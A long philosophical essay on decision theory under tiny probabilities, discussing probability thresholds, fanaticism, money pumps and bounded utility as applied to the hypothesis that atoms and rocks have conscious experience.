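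Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends this rule by appealing to Pascal's mugging and to an older puzzle, the St Petersburg game. A casino flips a coin until it lands heads, and pays 2ⁿ dollars if this takes *n* flips. The chance of needing exactly *n* flips is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible value of *n* adds one dollar to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. Someone who maximises expected money should give up everything she owns to play once, although she has a 1/2 chance of winning only $2. Monton concludes that in such situations maximisers will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason.

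A common defence of expected value theory is that it gives the best results in the long run, because over enough independent gambles the average result comes close to the expected value. Monton replies that we live only once, and not long enough to make that many gambles. Wilkinson thinks this reply is weaker in ethics, where so many people make decisions that some of their unlikely gambles will eventually succeed. But Wilkinson's point holds only if the gambles are independent, and gambles on hidden minds are not, because if atoms feel nothing, every sacrifice made for their sake achieves nothing, however many people make one.

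Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, collects the thresholds people have proposed. Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, a risk reasonable people don't worry about. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a man's risk of dying within a day at 47 and at 37. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, but thinks people may set their own thresholds within reason.

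These thresholds serve a different purpose from practical thresholds for moral consideration. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argued in 2023 that we owe some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and they counted 1 in 1,000 as non-negligible when applying this to AI systems. Their proposal concerns when people have to start taking a being's interests into account, so it doesn't imply that a 1 in 2,000 risk of killing somebody can be ignored.

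### What philosophers think about particles

A threshold removes hidden minds from the sum only if they are unlikely enough. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* report how professional philosophers answered a 2020 question about which groups have some conscious members. Of the 1,092 who answered, 2.01 per cent accepted or leaned towards including particles, compared with 7.23 per cent for plants and 34.52 per cent for flies. Another 89.10 per cent rejected or leaned against including particles.

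In the same survey, 7.55 per cent accepted or leaned towards panpsychism. The blog post *materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021) points out that this seems inconsistent with the 2 per cent for particles. Slightly different groups answered the two questions, and some panpsychists may think the fundamental conscious thing is the whole universe rather than a particle.

The survey counts people and doesn't measure their credences. A philosopher who rejects conscious particles might put the probability that they exist at 5 per cent or at one in a billion. The question also isn't quite the one we need, because someone could think that particles are conscious but have no welfare. Few people have published a credence. One exception is the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose rough guess is a one in 10¹⁰ chance that atoms are conscious.

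Still, someone with no settled view who takes some account of expert opinion could reasonably have a credence near 1 per cent. That is 100 times Buffon's threshold and 20 trillion times Monton's, so none of these thresholds would remove the hypothesis. As in Omar's case, the small number in her calculation is a weight rather than a credence, so a rule about probabilities doesn't apply to it. At that credence, the atoms within our reach outweigh even a reachable universe full of digital people if each atom has more than 2 × 10⁻³³ of a person's weight.

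Bentham's Bulldog could ignore atoms under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold but not under Monton's. Ruth, whose credence is 10⁻⁷⁰, could ignore them under any of the three.

The choice of threshold can also matter for the claim that empty space will fluctuate almost forever. Suppose someone gives this claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true and hidden minds an independent 1 in 100 chance of existing. The chance of both is 1 in 100,000, which she can ignore under Buffon's threshold but not under Condorcet's. If she counts it, the vacuum outweighs everything else she cares about. Her ethics would then depend on which of two figures about the deaths of middle-aged men she bases her threshold on.

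### A threshold for weights

Someone who wants to exclude atoms could add a second threshold and give no weight to any system whose implementation weight is below, say, one in a trillion. This has some appeal, since Bostrom already thinks a single logic gate's computation is too simple for experience. On Tomasik's view, the weight expresses how natural it is to describe a system as conscious, so he could decline to call a system conscious when the description fits this poorly, just as we don't call a pebble a table even though an ant could eat from it.

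But a low weight is unlike a low probability. If you ignore a one-in-a-trillion risk, you will almost certainly be fine, because the danger almost certainly isn't there. If weights measure amounts of experience, the experience is there even when the weight is low. Ignoring 10²⁷ systems with a weight of 10⁻¹³ each would mean ignoring as much experience as 100 trillion people have. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point with a thousand torturers who together put their victims in agony, though each only presses a button that makes every victim's pain imperceptibly worse.

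A cut-off at one in a trillion also creates a sudden jump. Those 10²⁷ systems would together count for as much as 10¹⁵ people if their weights were slightly above it, but for nothing if they were slightly below. This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's argument that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as a computer becomes less reliable.

People also can't be certain that a cut-off is correct. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of it, and gives the rest of her credence to a rule without one, must still count a thousandth of the atoms' expected welfare. To exclude that too, she would have to ignore probabilities of 1 in 1,000, including many of the dangers that people sensibly insure against.

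### How finely to divide the possibilities

A probability threshold removes hidden minds from the sum for people like Ruth, whose credence really is minute, but it has problems of its own. The first one Barrington (2022) lists in *Deontological decision theory* is that what we should do under the rule depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

Pruss (2022) gives a simple case in *How to discount small probabilities*. Somebody picks a whole number at random between −1 and some enormous number *N* and pays you that many dollars. You will almost certainly become very rich, and you can lose at most a dollar. But if *N* is large enough, every result has a probability below the threshold, and a rule that ignores each of them leaves nothing to evaluate.

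The same thing can happen with atoms. Someone with a 1 per cent credence that atoms matter could list every possible weight to 15 significant figures as a separate hypothesis. There are 900 trillion of these even within a single order of magnitude. If she spreads her credence evenly, each gets about 10⁻¹⁷, which is below Monton's threshold. She would then leave hidden minds out of the sum, although she is exactly as confident in them as before, and she could exclude tomorrow's weather in the same way.

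Careless division also leads people to prefer plainly worse options. In Kosonen's simplest example, the rule treats a tiny chance of a prize as equal to a certainty of nothing, even though the chance is obviously better. A defender can use the ignored outcomes to break ties, but Kosonen points out that this fails in more complicated cases.

For example, suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and a bet pays $10 if a coin lands heads. A second bet pays the same $10 on heads, but also lets the winner draw one of 100 tickets numbered 1 to 100 and adds that many cents to the prize. Each possible prize in the second bet has a probability of 0.5 per cent, so someone following the rule ignores all of them. That leaves only tails, so the second bet seems worthless, even though it pays more than the first whenever the coin lands heads.

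Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, offer a better version of the rule, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at the ends, except to break ties. An outcome is in the upper tail if the probability of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and in the lower tail if the probability of doing at least that badly is below it. In the coin example, this rule ignores the prize of $11 and counts the other 99, so the generous bet comes out better. Dividing the hypothesis about atoms more finely makes no difference, because the rule uses the combined probability of all outcomes at least as good as a given one.

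### Pennies, fees and circles

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, summarises an objection to tail discounting by the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs. Suppose a lottery almost certainly pays a penny but has a tiny chance of causing doom. A threshold rule treats the lottery as a sure penny, so under the rule you should play.

Suppose the chance of doom is 10⁻¹⁶, which is below Monton's threshold, and everyone on Earth gets the same offer once a second. If all eight billion always accept, the chance that they have destroyed the world passes 60 per cent in about two weeks, even though each person's next play adds a risk below the threshold.

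Kosonen describes a similar case with an asteroid and many defence systems. Each system has a tiny chance of stopping the asteroid, but together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores this tiny chance, nobody fires. If the operators instead ask what they can all achieve together, what each should do depends on how many others face the same choice, even if those others are far away and out of contact.

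Thresholds can also make people pay for something they could have had for free. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and you have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a second stage, where you can either save 10 lives for certain or take a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 10 million. Your current chance of saving the 10 million is only 1 in 10 million, so you ignore it and plan to save the 10. But if you reach the second stage, the chance will be 1 in 10,000, which is above the threshold, so you will gamble. Foreseeing this, you would pay a small fee now to commit yourself to saving the 10, although you could do that for free by sticking to your plan.

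Kosonen thinks this kind of exploitation, known as a money pump, may be the hardest problem for every version of the rule. The problem could arise in research on hidden minds. Someone who ignores such minds today may know that a certain discovery would raise her credence in them above the threshold and lead her to devote her life to atoms. By her present standards, she should pay to stop herself from acting on that discovery.

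Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that a threshold that changes with the situation doesn't avoid these problems. Since we sometimes have to count small-probability outcomes, as in Pruss's game, the rule needs a procedure for deciding which ones to ignore. Cibinel argues that any precise procedure either leads to fanatical choices or ranks options in a circle.

A circle is easy to produce. Take a rule that ignores a prize if it is more than 1,000 times less likely than the prize it is competing with, and three options:

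- A saves one life for certain.
- B has a 1 in 500 chance of saving a million lives.
- C has a 1 in 250,000 chance of saving a trillion lives.

B beats A because its prize is only 500 times less likely than A's and its expected value is 2,000 lives. C beats B because its prize is only 500 times less likely than B's and its expected value is four million lives. But C's prize is 250,000 times less likely than A's, so the rule excludes it and A beats C. Raising the limit from 1,000 to a million would remove this cycle by making C beat A, but raising it indefinitely would bring back fanaticism.

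### The case for accepting long shots

Given these difficulties, some philosophers would rather accept fanaticism. Wilkinson begins with a choice he calls Dyson's wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You can give $2,000 either to a charity that will prevent one death from malaria by providing bednets, or to research on computing with positronium. Positronium is a form of matter in which an electron is bound to its antiparticle, and it should be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that people will run infinitely many blissful lives on positronium and that they could not have done so without your gift. Expected value theory favours the research even if the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

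Wilkinson admits that this sounds absurd but doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* accepts that first impressions can mislead us but replies that opposition to fanaticism only gets stronger with reflection.

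In his other arguments, Wilkinson tries to show that rejecting fanaticism is worse. One of them proceeds by small steps, which Beckstead and Thomas present as a story. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you 10 years with a probability of 0.999. This seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and reduces the probability by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, your ticket has a probability below 1 in 10²¹ of giving you 10^50,000 years, and you die that night.

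If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first. The textbook chapter *Tiny probabilities of great value* notes that you could have stopped early, with a probability above 0.99 of getting ten billion years. Most people would want to stop somewhere, but it is hard to say which trade is the first bad one.

Given the probabilities in the story, Monton's threshold implies that you should accept trade 35,214, which leaves you with slightly more than 1 chance in 2 quadrillion, and refuse trade 35,215, which leaves you with slightly less. Accepting trade 35,214 is unattractive because by then you have exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death, so the threshold hasn't usefully protected you from fanaticism. Refusing trade 35,215 is also unattractive, because it is exactly as generous as all the others. Kosonen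 suggests that a vague threshold might soften the problem, but people would still have to stop somewhere in the vague region.

### Ancient Egypt

Another of Wilkinson's arguments concerns events that nobody can affect. Suppose someone prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, however large. She also accepts *stochastic dominance*, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some. This principle is so weak that almost everybody accepts it. It doesn't settle her choice by itself, because the safe option is more likely to save at least one life and the risky option is more likely to save a great many.

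But the total value of the world depends on everything that has ever happened, including how well life went in ancient Egypt, which she doesn't know. For any level of total value *L*, saving one life brings the total up to *L* only if everything else falls short of it by one life or less. The long shot does so in most cases where everything else falls short of *L* and the gamble succeeds. If she is unsure enough about history, a shortfall that small can be less than a billionth as likely as a shortfall of any size. When this holds for every *L*, and the prize is large enough, stochastic dominance favours the long shot.

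She therefore has to take the gamble because of her uncertainty about Egypt, even though neither option can change what happened there. For these odds, Wilkinson's condition holds if her beliefs about the past follow a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails) with a scale of at least a billion lives.

Suppose her uncertainty is instead about the ancient Indus Valley, and she could resolve it with years of archaeology. Whatever she found, she would go back to preferring the certain life. She already knows this, but she has to choose the long shot until she has done the research. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. She could avoid it by letting the value of past events change her ranking, but then even somebody who knew exactly what happened in Egypt would have to take it into account before deciding whom to save.

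Hidden minds could create far more uncertainty about total welfare than ancient Egypt does. The minds an agent can't affect cancel out of every comparison if she maximises expected value, but they may not if she rejects fanaticism and accepts stochastic dominance. If she is confident that matter has welfare but has no idea how much, or whether it is good or bad on balance, her uncertainty about the total may be wide enough to make her favour long shots unrelated to hidden minds, as a fanatic would.

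### Reckless, timid or going in circles

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value risky options has at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory implies fanaticism. A *timid* theory sometimes rules out accepting even a very slight drop in the probability of a gain, however much larger the gain becomes. A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Expected value theory is reckless if value has no upper limit. Tail discounting is timid, and so is any theory that puts a limit on value.

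They also argue that timid theories depend strangely on distant places. Suppose there is a small probability *p* that *n* people will live in a galaxy we can't affect. We can create *n* people here if some other circumstance occurs, which has a probability *q* less than a trillionth of *p*. Or we can create a trillion times as many people here if the distant people exist. The second option seems obviously better, since it would create a trillion times as many people and is more than a trillion times as likely to succeed.

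Now suppose *p* is just below the threshold and *p* + *q* is just above it. With the first option, the probability that the universe contains at least *n* of these people is *p* + *q*, so they count. With the second, the probability that it contains any is only *p*, so tail discounting uses them only to break ties. It therefore favours the first option, which creates fewer people with a lower probability, because of what might be happening in a distant galaxy.

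Jeffrey Sanford Russell, in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2023), doubts that either this argument or the one about the Indus Valley succeeds, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. The St Petersburg game illustrates the conflict for the Indus Valley argument. Suppose a fanatic has a ticket that saves 2ⁿ lives, and someone offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game that has the same odds but always saves one life fewer. She should refuse, because the other ticket is a worse version of her own.

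But suppose she checks her own result first. It will be finite, whether it is 8 lives or 8 million, and the other ticket still has an infinite expected value, so she would want to swap. She therefore knows in advance that any result would change her mind. Wilkinson accused people who reject fanaticism of the same inconsistency.

The argument about distant galaxies relies on separability, the idea that events we can't affect should never matter to a choice. Kosonen explains that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance when events here and far away are correlated, and quotes Russell's comment that the conflict "looks like very bad news for Separability". Threshold rules do somewhat worse, since they can violate separability even when the two sets of events are independent.

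Russell shows that narrower versions of both principles can still support fanaticism, and thinks all the consistent views are very strange. This weakens the case for accepting fanaticism more than it strengthens the case for a threshold. Someone who ignores hidden minds because they are too unlikely can fairly answer that fanatics also make choices they know they would reverse. But she still has to accept the lottery with the penny and refuse trade 35,215.

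### Leaving out what we know to be false

Under the rule in *Knowledge-first decision theory*, people should leave out any possibility they know to be false, even if their credence in it is slightly above zero, and then maximise expected value. This rule doesn't need a numerical threshold. Pascal knows the mugger has no magical powers, so he can keep his wallet.

The theory has some of the same problems as thresholds. Kosonen imagines two lottery tickets. You know that the first, which pays a fortune for matching all seven numbers, won't win, but you don't know this about the second, which pays a modest prize for matching at least five. If you then learn that you have matched five, you no longer know that you haven't matched all seven, and you would swap the modest prize for the ticket you previously considered worthless. As in the two-stage gamble, you would pay beforehand to prevent the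 swap.

If the theory works at all, it may let us ignore the contrived people in rocks. A philosopher who has studied Putnam's theorem and rejected it might reasonably claim to know that a rock isn't in love. It is harder to claim to know that very simple computations don't matter at all, because Tomasik treats whether they matter as a question about what to value, and Baker argues that we rarely have that kind of knowledge about morality.

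Baker considers what happens when people treat rival moral theories as they would treat rival hypotheses about the world. Any moral theory has an *amplified* version, which recommends the same actions for the same reasons but on which everything is, for example, a million times more important. The amplified version's advice and explanations are the same as the original's, and it is no more complicated, so we can't reject it on those grounds. We could reject it only on raw intuition, and Baker doubts that intuition can give us knowledge that every amplified theory is false.

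Baker adds an argument about margins of error. If you glance into a hall of exactly fifty people and judge that it holds at least fifty, you are right, but you don't know it, because you could easily have made the same judgement if there were forty-nine. Similarly, suppose a theory becomes fanatical when we amplify it by a factor of *k* or more, and you reject the version amplified by exactly *k* because it is fanatical. You would probably also have rejected a version amplified by slightly less, which isn't fanatical. Your judgement that the theory is fanatical is therefore too unreliable to count as knowledge.

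This second argument applies only to theories near the borderline. You can know at a glance that the hall holds fewer than a million people, and for the same reason you might know that a theory amplified by 10¹⁰⁰ is false. Baker's first argument has no such limit, since the amplified theory supports the same advice and explanations however large the factor is.

A similar problem of precision arises for atoms without any amplification. Someone can safely leave them out of the sum only if she knows that each atom either falls below the break-even weight or doesn't matter at all. She can't know this from a general sense that atoms hardly matter.

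## Putting an upper limit on value

Someone who can't say how little an atom matters could instead limit how much all the atoms together can matter. She keeps every probability the same and maximises expected *utility*, where utility rises with an outcome's value but not necessarily in proportion to it. A utility function is *bounded* if it always stays between two finite limits.

Baker uses the function

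U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and is almost straight near zero. Small values hardly change, so U(5) is 5.00 and U(10) is 9.97. Larger values shrink. U(100) is 76.2, U(1,000) is just under 100, and no finite value gets all the way to 100.

Baker tests the function on a case where an agent has to choose between two actions and is unsure which of two moral theories is true. Each theory gives each action a *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the moral reason to do it.

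| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Fanatical theory (credence 0.00001) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action, choiceworthiness | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Second action, choiceworthiness | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |
| First action, utility | 9.97 | 5 | about 9.97 |
| Second action, utility | 5 | 100 | about 5 |

If the agent maximises expected choiceworthiness, the fanatical theory adds 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 to the score of the second action, so she should choose that action even though she is almost certain that the first is right. If she applies U to the values first, the fanatical theory adds only 0.001 and the first action scores higher. Raising the stake from a million to a trillion would not change this result.

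A limit also deals with the St Petersburg game because it makes every gamble's expected value finite, as *Evaluating the Infinite* notes. If the game paid in lives instead of dollars, its expected utility under Baker's function would be about 7.3, so playing once would be about as good as saving seven people for certain.

### Limiting the difference an agent makes

Baker doesn't discuss hidden minds, and the analysis of them here doesn't come from the literature on bounded utility. That analysis depends on whether *x* stands for the difference an action makes or for the total value of the world, including everything the agent can't affect.

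Suppose *x* is the difference an action makes to welfare, and its value is capped at the welfare of *L* people by the function U(x) = *L* × tanh(x/*L*). A hypothesis with credence *p* can then change the action's expected utility by at most *p* × *L*, however many hidden minds the action affects. On Bentham's Bulldog's figures, turning the asteroid into a computer had a one in 10¹⁰ chance of destroying as much welfare as 7 × 10¹⁷ people have, which is an expected loss of 70 million people's welfare. If *L* is a billion, the expected loss is at most a tenth of one person's welfare, so the engineers can go ahead.

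The higher someone's credence, the lower the limit has to be. To guarantee that atoms never outweigh one digital mind, *L* must be no more than 1/*p*. Someone with a credence of 1 per cent would need a limit of at most 100 people. She would then have to say that saving a thousand people is only 1.3 times as good as saving a hundred, which seems at least as bad as worrying about asteroids.

Limiting the difference has one clear attraction. The author of the blog post *how do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* hopes it will answer the objection about ancient Egypt, since an agent who considers only the difference she makes doesn't need to know how much welfare the world already contains. The author also fears that it makes preferences go in a circle, and it can. Suppose three situations are equally likely, and three options save different numbers of people in each:

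| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| B | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 100 |

Compared with A, B saves 100 more people in two situations and 200 fewer in the third. Under Baker's function, each gain is worth 76.2 and the loss is worth 96.4, so B beats A. By the same arithmetic, C beats B and A beats C, even though all three options offer the same chances of saving 0, 100 or 200 people.

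An agent can avoid this circle by always measuring value relative to what would happen if she did nothing. But then the value of what she does depends on how she divides it into decisions. If *L* is a billion, saving ten billion people in one decision adds a billion to her utility, while saving them in ten decisions of a billion each adds a total of 7.6 billion.

### Limiting the value of the whole world

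Now let *x* be the total value of the world. The derivative of U gives the utility that one more person's welfare adds when the world already contains *x*:

U′(x) = 1 − tanh²(x/*L*)

| Net welfare already in the world | Utility added by one more happy person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| *L* | 0.42 |
| 2*L* | 0.07 |
| 10*L* | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100*L* | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |

Suppose *L* is 10³⁰ people, or 10²⁰ times the population of Earth. If atoms are conscious, each has a ten-billionth of our capacity for welfare, and all of them are as happy as they can be, the observable universe contains as much welfare as 10⁷⁰ people, which is 10⁴⁰ times the limit. U is then *saturated*, meaning it is so close to its limit that nothing anyone does makes a noticeable difference. Feeding a child adds practically no utility, and neither does filling a galaxy with happy people. Nobody could lower total welfare enough to change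 this, because only about 5 per cent of the atoms are within reach.

This removes hidden minds from the decision. Suppose someone is comparing two options, A and B. If atoms have minds, the options differ in utility by practically nothing. If they don't, and the rest of the world is far below the limit, the difference is about A − B. Her expected difference is therefore

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × (A − B)

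The factor (1 − *p*) is the same for every option she compares, so it doesn't change how she ranks them. She should therefore choose as if she were certain that atoms feel nothing.

A probability threshold helps only someone with a very low credence, but saturation works just as well at a credence of 1 per cent or even 99 per cent. At 99 per cent, she is nearly sure that converting the asteroid would destroy as much happiness as 7 × 10¹⁷ people have, yet saturation implies that she should still approve it for the sake of one digital mind, which is hard to accept.

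Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case called "lingering doubt". Historians in a utopia report an equally happy past, but there is a slight chance that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already so close to the limit that the first policy adds almost nothing, so the second may be better. A limit was meant to keep people from staking everything on a possibility they hardly believe in, but even with a limit, both the people in this utopia and the person with the asteroid are supposed to do that.

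Value also saturates only when the total is enormous, so an upper limit doesn't help Omar, whose atoms are worth only twenty billion people even if his hypothesis is true.

### When good and bad nearly cancel

The total in U is net welfare, so vast amounts of happiness and suffering could cancel out and leave it close to zero. Suppose each atom is as likely to be happy as unhappy, independently of the others. The net total for *N* atoms is then typically about √*N* times the welfare of one. For 10⁸⁰ atoms, each with a ten-billionth of a person's capacity for welfare, that is equivalent to the welfare of 10⁴⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10³⁰ people, which happens to equal the limit.

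U still rises with total welfare at totals of this size. Averaged over the possible totals, a change in welfare keeps about 60 per cent of its value, so the expected loss from converting the asteroid is about 42 million people's welfare instead of 70 million. This still outweighs the gain of one digital mind, so the engineers should stop.

They should also stop if they think the chance of such a balance, given that atoms are conscious, is above one in 42 million, because the expected loss is then greater than one person's welfare. So someone who accepts saturation can avoid the argument's conclusion only if she is extremely confident that matter is not evenly balanced.

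She may have grounds for that confidence, because a rough balance between happiness and suffering is not enough. If happiness exceeded suffering by one part in 10³⁸ of the atoms' total capacity, the surplus would equal the welfare of 10³² people. That is 100 times the limit, so U would be saturated again. Tomasik thinks processes resembling attraction and aversion should roughly balance, but the exception requires something more like a law of nature that makes them balance almost perfectly. Still, one in 42 million is a small probability to require for an undiscovered symmetry in physics.

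Someone who thinks matter is equally likely to be happy or unhappy has an expected total of zero, but the actual total would be enormous in either case, not balanced near zero. U is as flat near its lower limit as near its upper one, so the hypothesis still doesn't affect her decision.

The positive and negative value of the people that contrived interpretations find in rocks may cancel exactly, since any such interpretation can be reversed. These people would then not saturate U, but no action could change their total value.

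### What one more person is worth

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton rejects bounded value on ethical grounds, because we can always add more "sweet little orphans" to the calculation and each one's welfare matters as much as that of the orphans already in it. Baker agrees that a person's welfare is equally important no matter who else exists. If value saturates, the vast amount of happiness in granite makes a child's toothache on Earth unimportant.

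A defender can reply that the limit applies to utility, not value. On this reading, which Baker prefers, each orphan saved adds as much value as the last, and U flattens out because the agent is cautious about risk. She would still save an additional orphan if doing so required no sacrifice, since U never stops rising.

But she has to be extremely cautious. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second gamble gives you 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years already brings you close enough to the limit, you should take the first gamble, giving up a 50% chance of about 10⁸⁰ more happy years to avoid an equal chance of one more second of misery.

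People affected by a cautious agent's choices may also wish she were less cautious. Suppose 100 people can either each have one unit of welfare for certain or share a coin toss that gives each of them 2.2 units on heads and nothing on tails. The toss gives each person an expected 1.1 units, so they all prefer it if they care only about expected welfare. But Baker's function, applied to the total, gives the certain option a utility of 76.2 and the toss only 48.8, so the agent chooses the certain option against everyone's wishes. A talk at the Australian National University presented a general result that any decision theory with bounded utility, when combined with a view on which welfare adds up, conflicts with the principle that we should prefer what gives everyone better prospects.

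Baker shows that a limit can also hide large differences in stakes. An agent has a credence of 0.49 in one moral theory and 0.51 in another. The first theory assigns 100,000 to one action and nothing to the alternative. The second assigns 10,000 to the alternative and nothing to the first action. Without a limit, the expected scores are 49,000 and 5,100, and it seems clear that she should choose the first action. But U turns both 100,000 and 10,000 into 100, so the expected scores become 49 and 51, and she should choose the alternative. A higher limit would fix this case, but the same problem would arise with larger numbers.

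A limit on the total also makes our duties depend on places we can never reach. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if wonderful things that happened long ago in remote galaxies have brought the world close enough to its upper limit, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty is trivial. The post *concerns with difference making risk aversion* raises the same difficulty for any bounded function of the state of the world. Hidden minds make the dependence even stranger, since our duties to the poor would vary with how happy the minds in those galaxies' rocks are.

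The welfare of ordinary people could also bring total value close to the limit. If the limit is 10³⁰, Newberry's estimate of 10⁵⁴ future lives exceeds it by a factor of 10²⁴. Someone confident that those lives will exist and be happy would have almost no reason to help anyone now, even if rocks feel nothing. Her decisions would depend mainly on scenarios in which the rest of the world contains little net welfare, however improbable.

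### Losses

The argument about physics is often about suffering, so utility needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Without a lower limit, a tiny chance that atoms are in agony will still dominate expected-value calculations.

Putting a lower limit on utility makes an agent reckless about harm. Under Baker's function, the certain suffering of 100 people has a utility of −76.2, while a 75 per cent chance of a million people suffering has a utility of −75. The agent should therefore prefer the gamble, although it causes 7,500 times as much suffering on average. Baker notes that this willingness to take risks is what prevents fanaticism about losses, so the remedy cannot work without it. Beckstead and Thomas find such risk-taking less plausible than extreme caution about gains. They also doubt that additional years of bad life become less bad as they accumulate.

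If matter suffers on balance, utility would already be almost at its lower limit, so creating or rescuing a billion tortured people would make practically no difference to it. Tomasik and others who prioritize reducing suffering could hardly accept that.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a different theory of caution, risk-weighted expected utility theory, which adjusts probabilities instead of utilities. In Baker's example, the agent squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. A coin toss that yields 10 units or nothing is then worth (1/2)² × 10 = 2.5 units instead of 5. Ruth's credence of 10⁻⁷⁰ in conscious atoms would become 10⁻¹⁴⁰, and 10⁸⁰ happy atoms would be worth 10⁻⁶⁰ of a person to her.

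However, squaring a small probability doesn't make it zero, so a large enough prize can still determine the choice, and an almost endless future of fluctuating empty space is large enough. For losses, the adjustment works in the wrong direction. If an action has a small probability *p* of a loss *D* and otherwise changes nothing, its risk-weighted value is −*D* × (1 − (1 − *p*)²), or about −2*pD*. A cautious agent who fears that converting the asteroid would harm its atoms should therefore give that harm about twice as much weight as an expected-value maximiser would.

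The theory could avoid fanaticism by treating small enough probabilities as zero, but that brings back the problems of thresholds. It could also limit utility. Beckstead and Thomas observe that this limit can't be explained as caution, because the adjusted probabilities already represent the agent's attitude to risk. It would have to be a limit on value, which Monton objected to.

### Being unsure about the limit

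Some philosophers argue that every rational person's utility function is bounded. Baker replies that it seems reasonable to value happy days at a constant rate, as Pascal does when he meets the mugger, and to be neutral about risk. At least, nobody can be certain that this is irrational. An agent who takes moral uncertainty seriously should therefore be uncertain whether to apply a limit and how high to set it.

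In the example with the stake of a million, maximising expected choiceworthiness scores the first action 10 and the second 15, while maximising bounded utility scores the first 9.97 and the second 5. If the stake becomes infinite, the second action's score becomes infinite under the first rule but stays at about 5 under the bounded rule. An agent who follows the bounded rule then has to ignore a rival rule on which infinitely more is at stake. Baker says this may be right but needs an argument.

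Baker doesn't average the two rules, since we have no accepted theory of how to do it. If we averaged them in the obvious way, weighting each by its probability of being correct, a small doubt about the limit would restore fanaticism. With a stake of a trillion, the second action scores about ten million higher under the unbounded rule, and the first scores about five higher under the bounded rule. The second action has the higher average if the agent gives the unbounded rule more than about one chance in two million of being correct.

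Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar result without assuming that rival theories measure value on a common scale. Suppose each theory of value you take seriously ranks options by its own expected utility, and so do you. Suppose also that you never go against a unanimous verdict of those theories, and that when some prefer an option and none object, you prefer it too. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of theirs:

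*u* = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₙ*u*ₙ

where every weight α is greater than zero. If *u*₁ has no upper limit and the other theories also regard larger gains as better, then *u* has no upper limit either, however small α₁ is. Any credence at all in an unbounded theory is enough to make you a fanatic.

People who don't want to treat rival theories as on a par in this way can normalise them, or give up maximising across them. Baker mentions another reply, which is to accept the bounded rule without hedging. On this view, which Baker calls *hard externalism* about decision theory, an agent who is uncertain which decision theory is true ought to follow the true one, and there is no further rule for hedging between them. If the true theory has a suitable limit, she ought to ignore the unbounded rule, however high the stakes are according to that rule.

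The reply is consistent, but it needs some defence. Its supporters want a rule for people who are uncertain about morality but not for those who are uncertain about decision theory, although both may be equally unsure what to do. It also works only if the true theory has a limit. If it has none, hard externalism implies that the agent ought to act fanatically, even if she is almost sure that she shouldn't.

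## Treating the question as moral uncertainty

Every calculation so far has multiplied the credence *p* by the weight *w*. Similarly, an insurer treats a 1 per cent chance of a house burning down as a loss of a hundredth of a house. This works because she can use the same price for the house whether or not there is a fire. Tomasik doubts that the calculation for hidden minds works this way. He thinks that whether a rock's mind matters is largely a question about what to value, and that people with different values have no common scale for measuring value.

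### Fact or attitude

In an essay on Reducing Suffering about interpreting physical systems, Tomasik describes consciousness as something we attribute to a system when we take a "phenomenal stance" towards it. He imagines writing a "sentience classifier", a program that takes a full physical description of a system and returns an emotion and a number. It might return −50 for a minute of drowning and −400 for a minute of burning alive. The programmer has no independent set of correct answers, so she trains the program on cases she feels sure about, and when its output surprises her she changes either the program or her mind. Two programmers could agree about every particle in a rock and still write classifiers that give it different numbers, and on Tomasik's view neither would be wrong about the rock.

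Tomasik's comparison of minds with tables also gives him an answer to Putnam's case against functionalism. A sculptor could carve a table out of any large enough block of marble, so in a sense every block contains one, but nobody concludes that being a table has nothing to do with shape.

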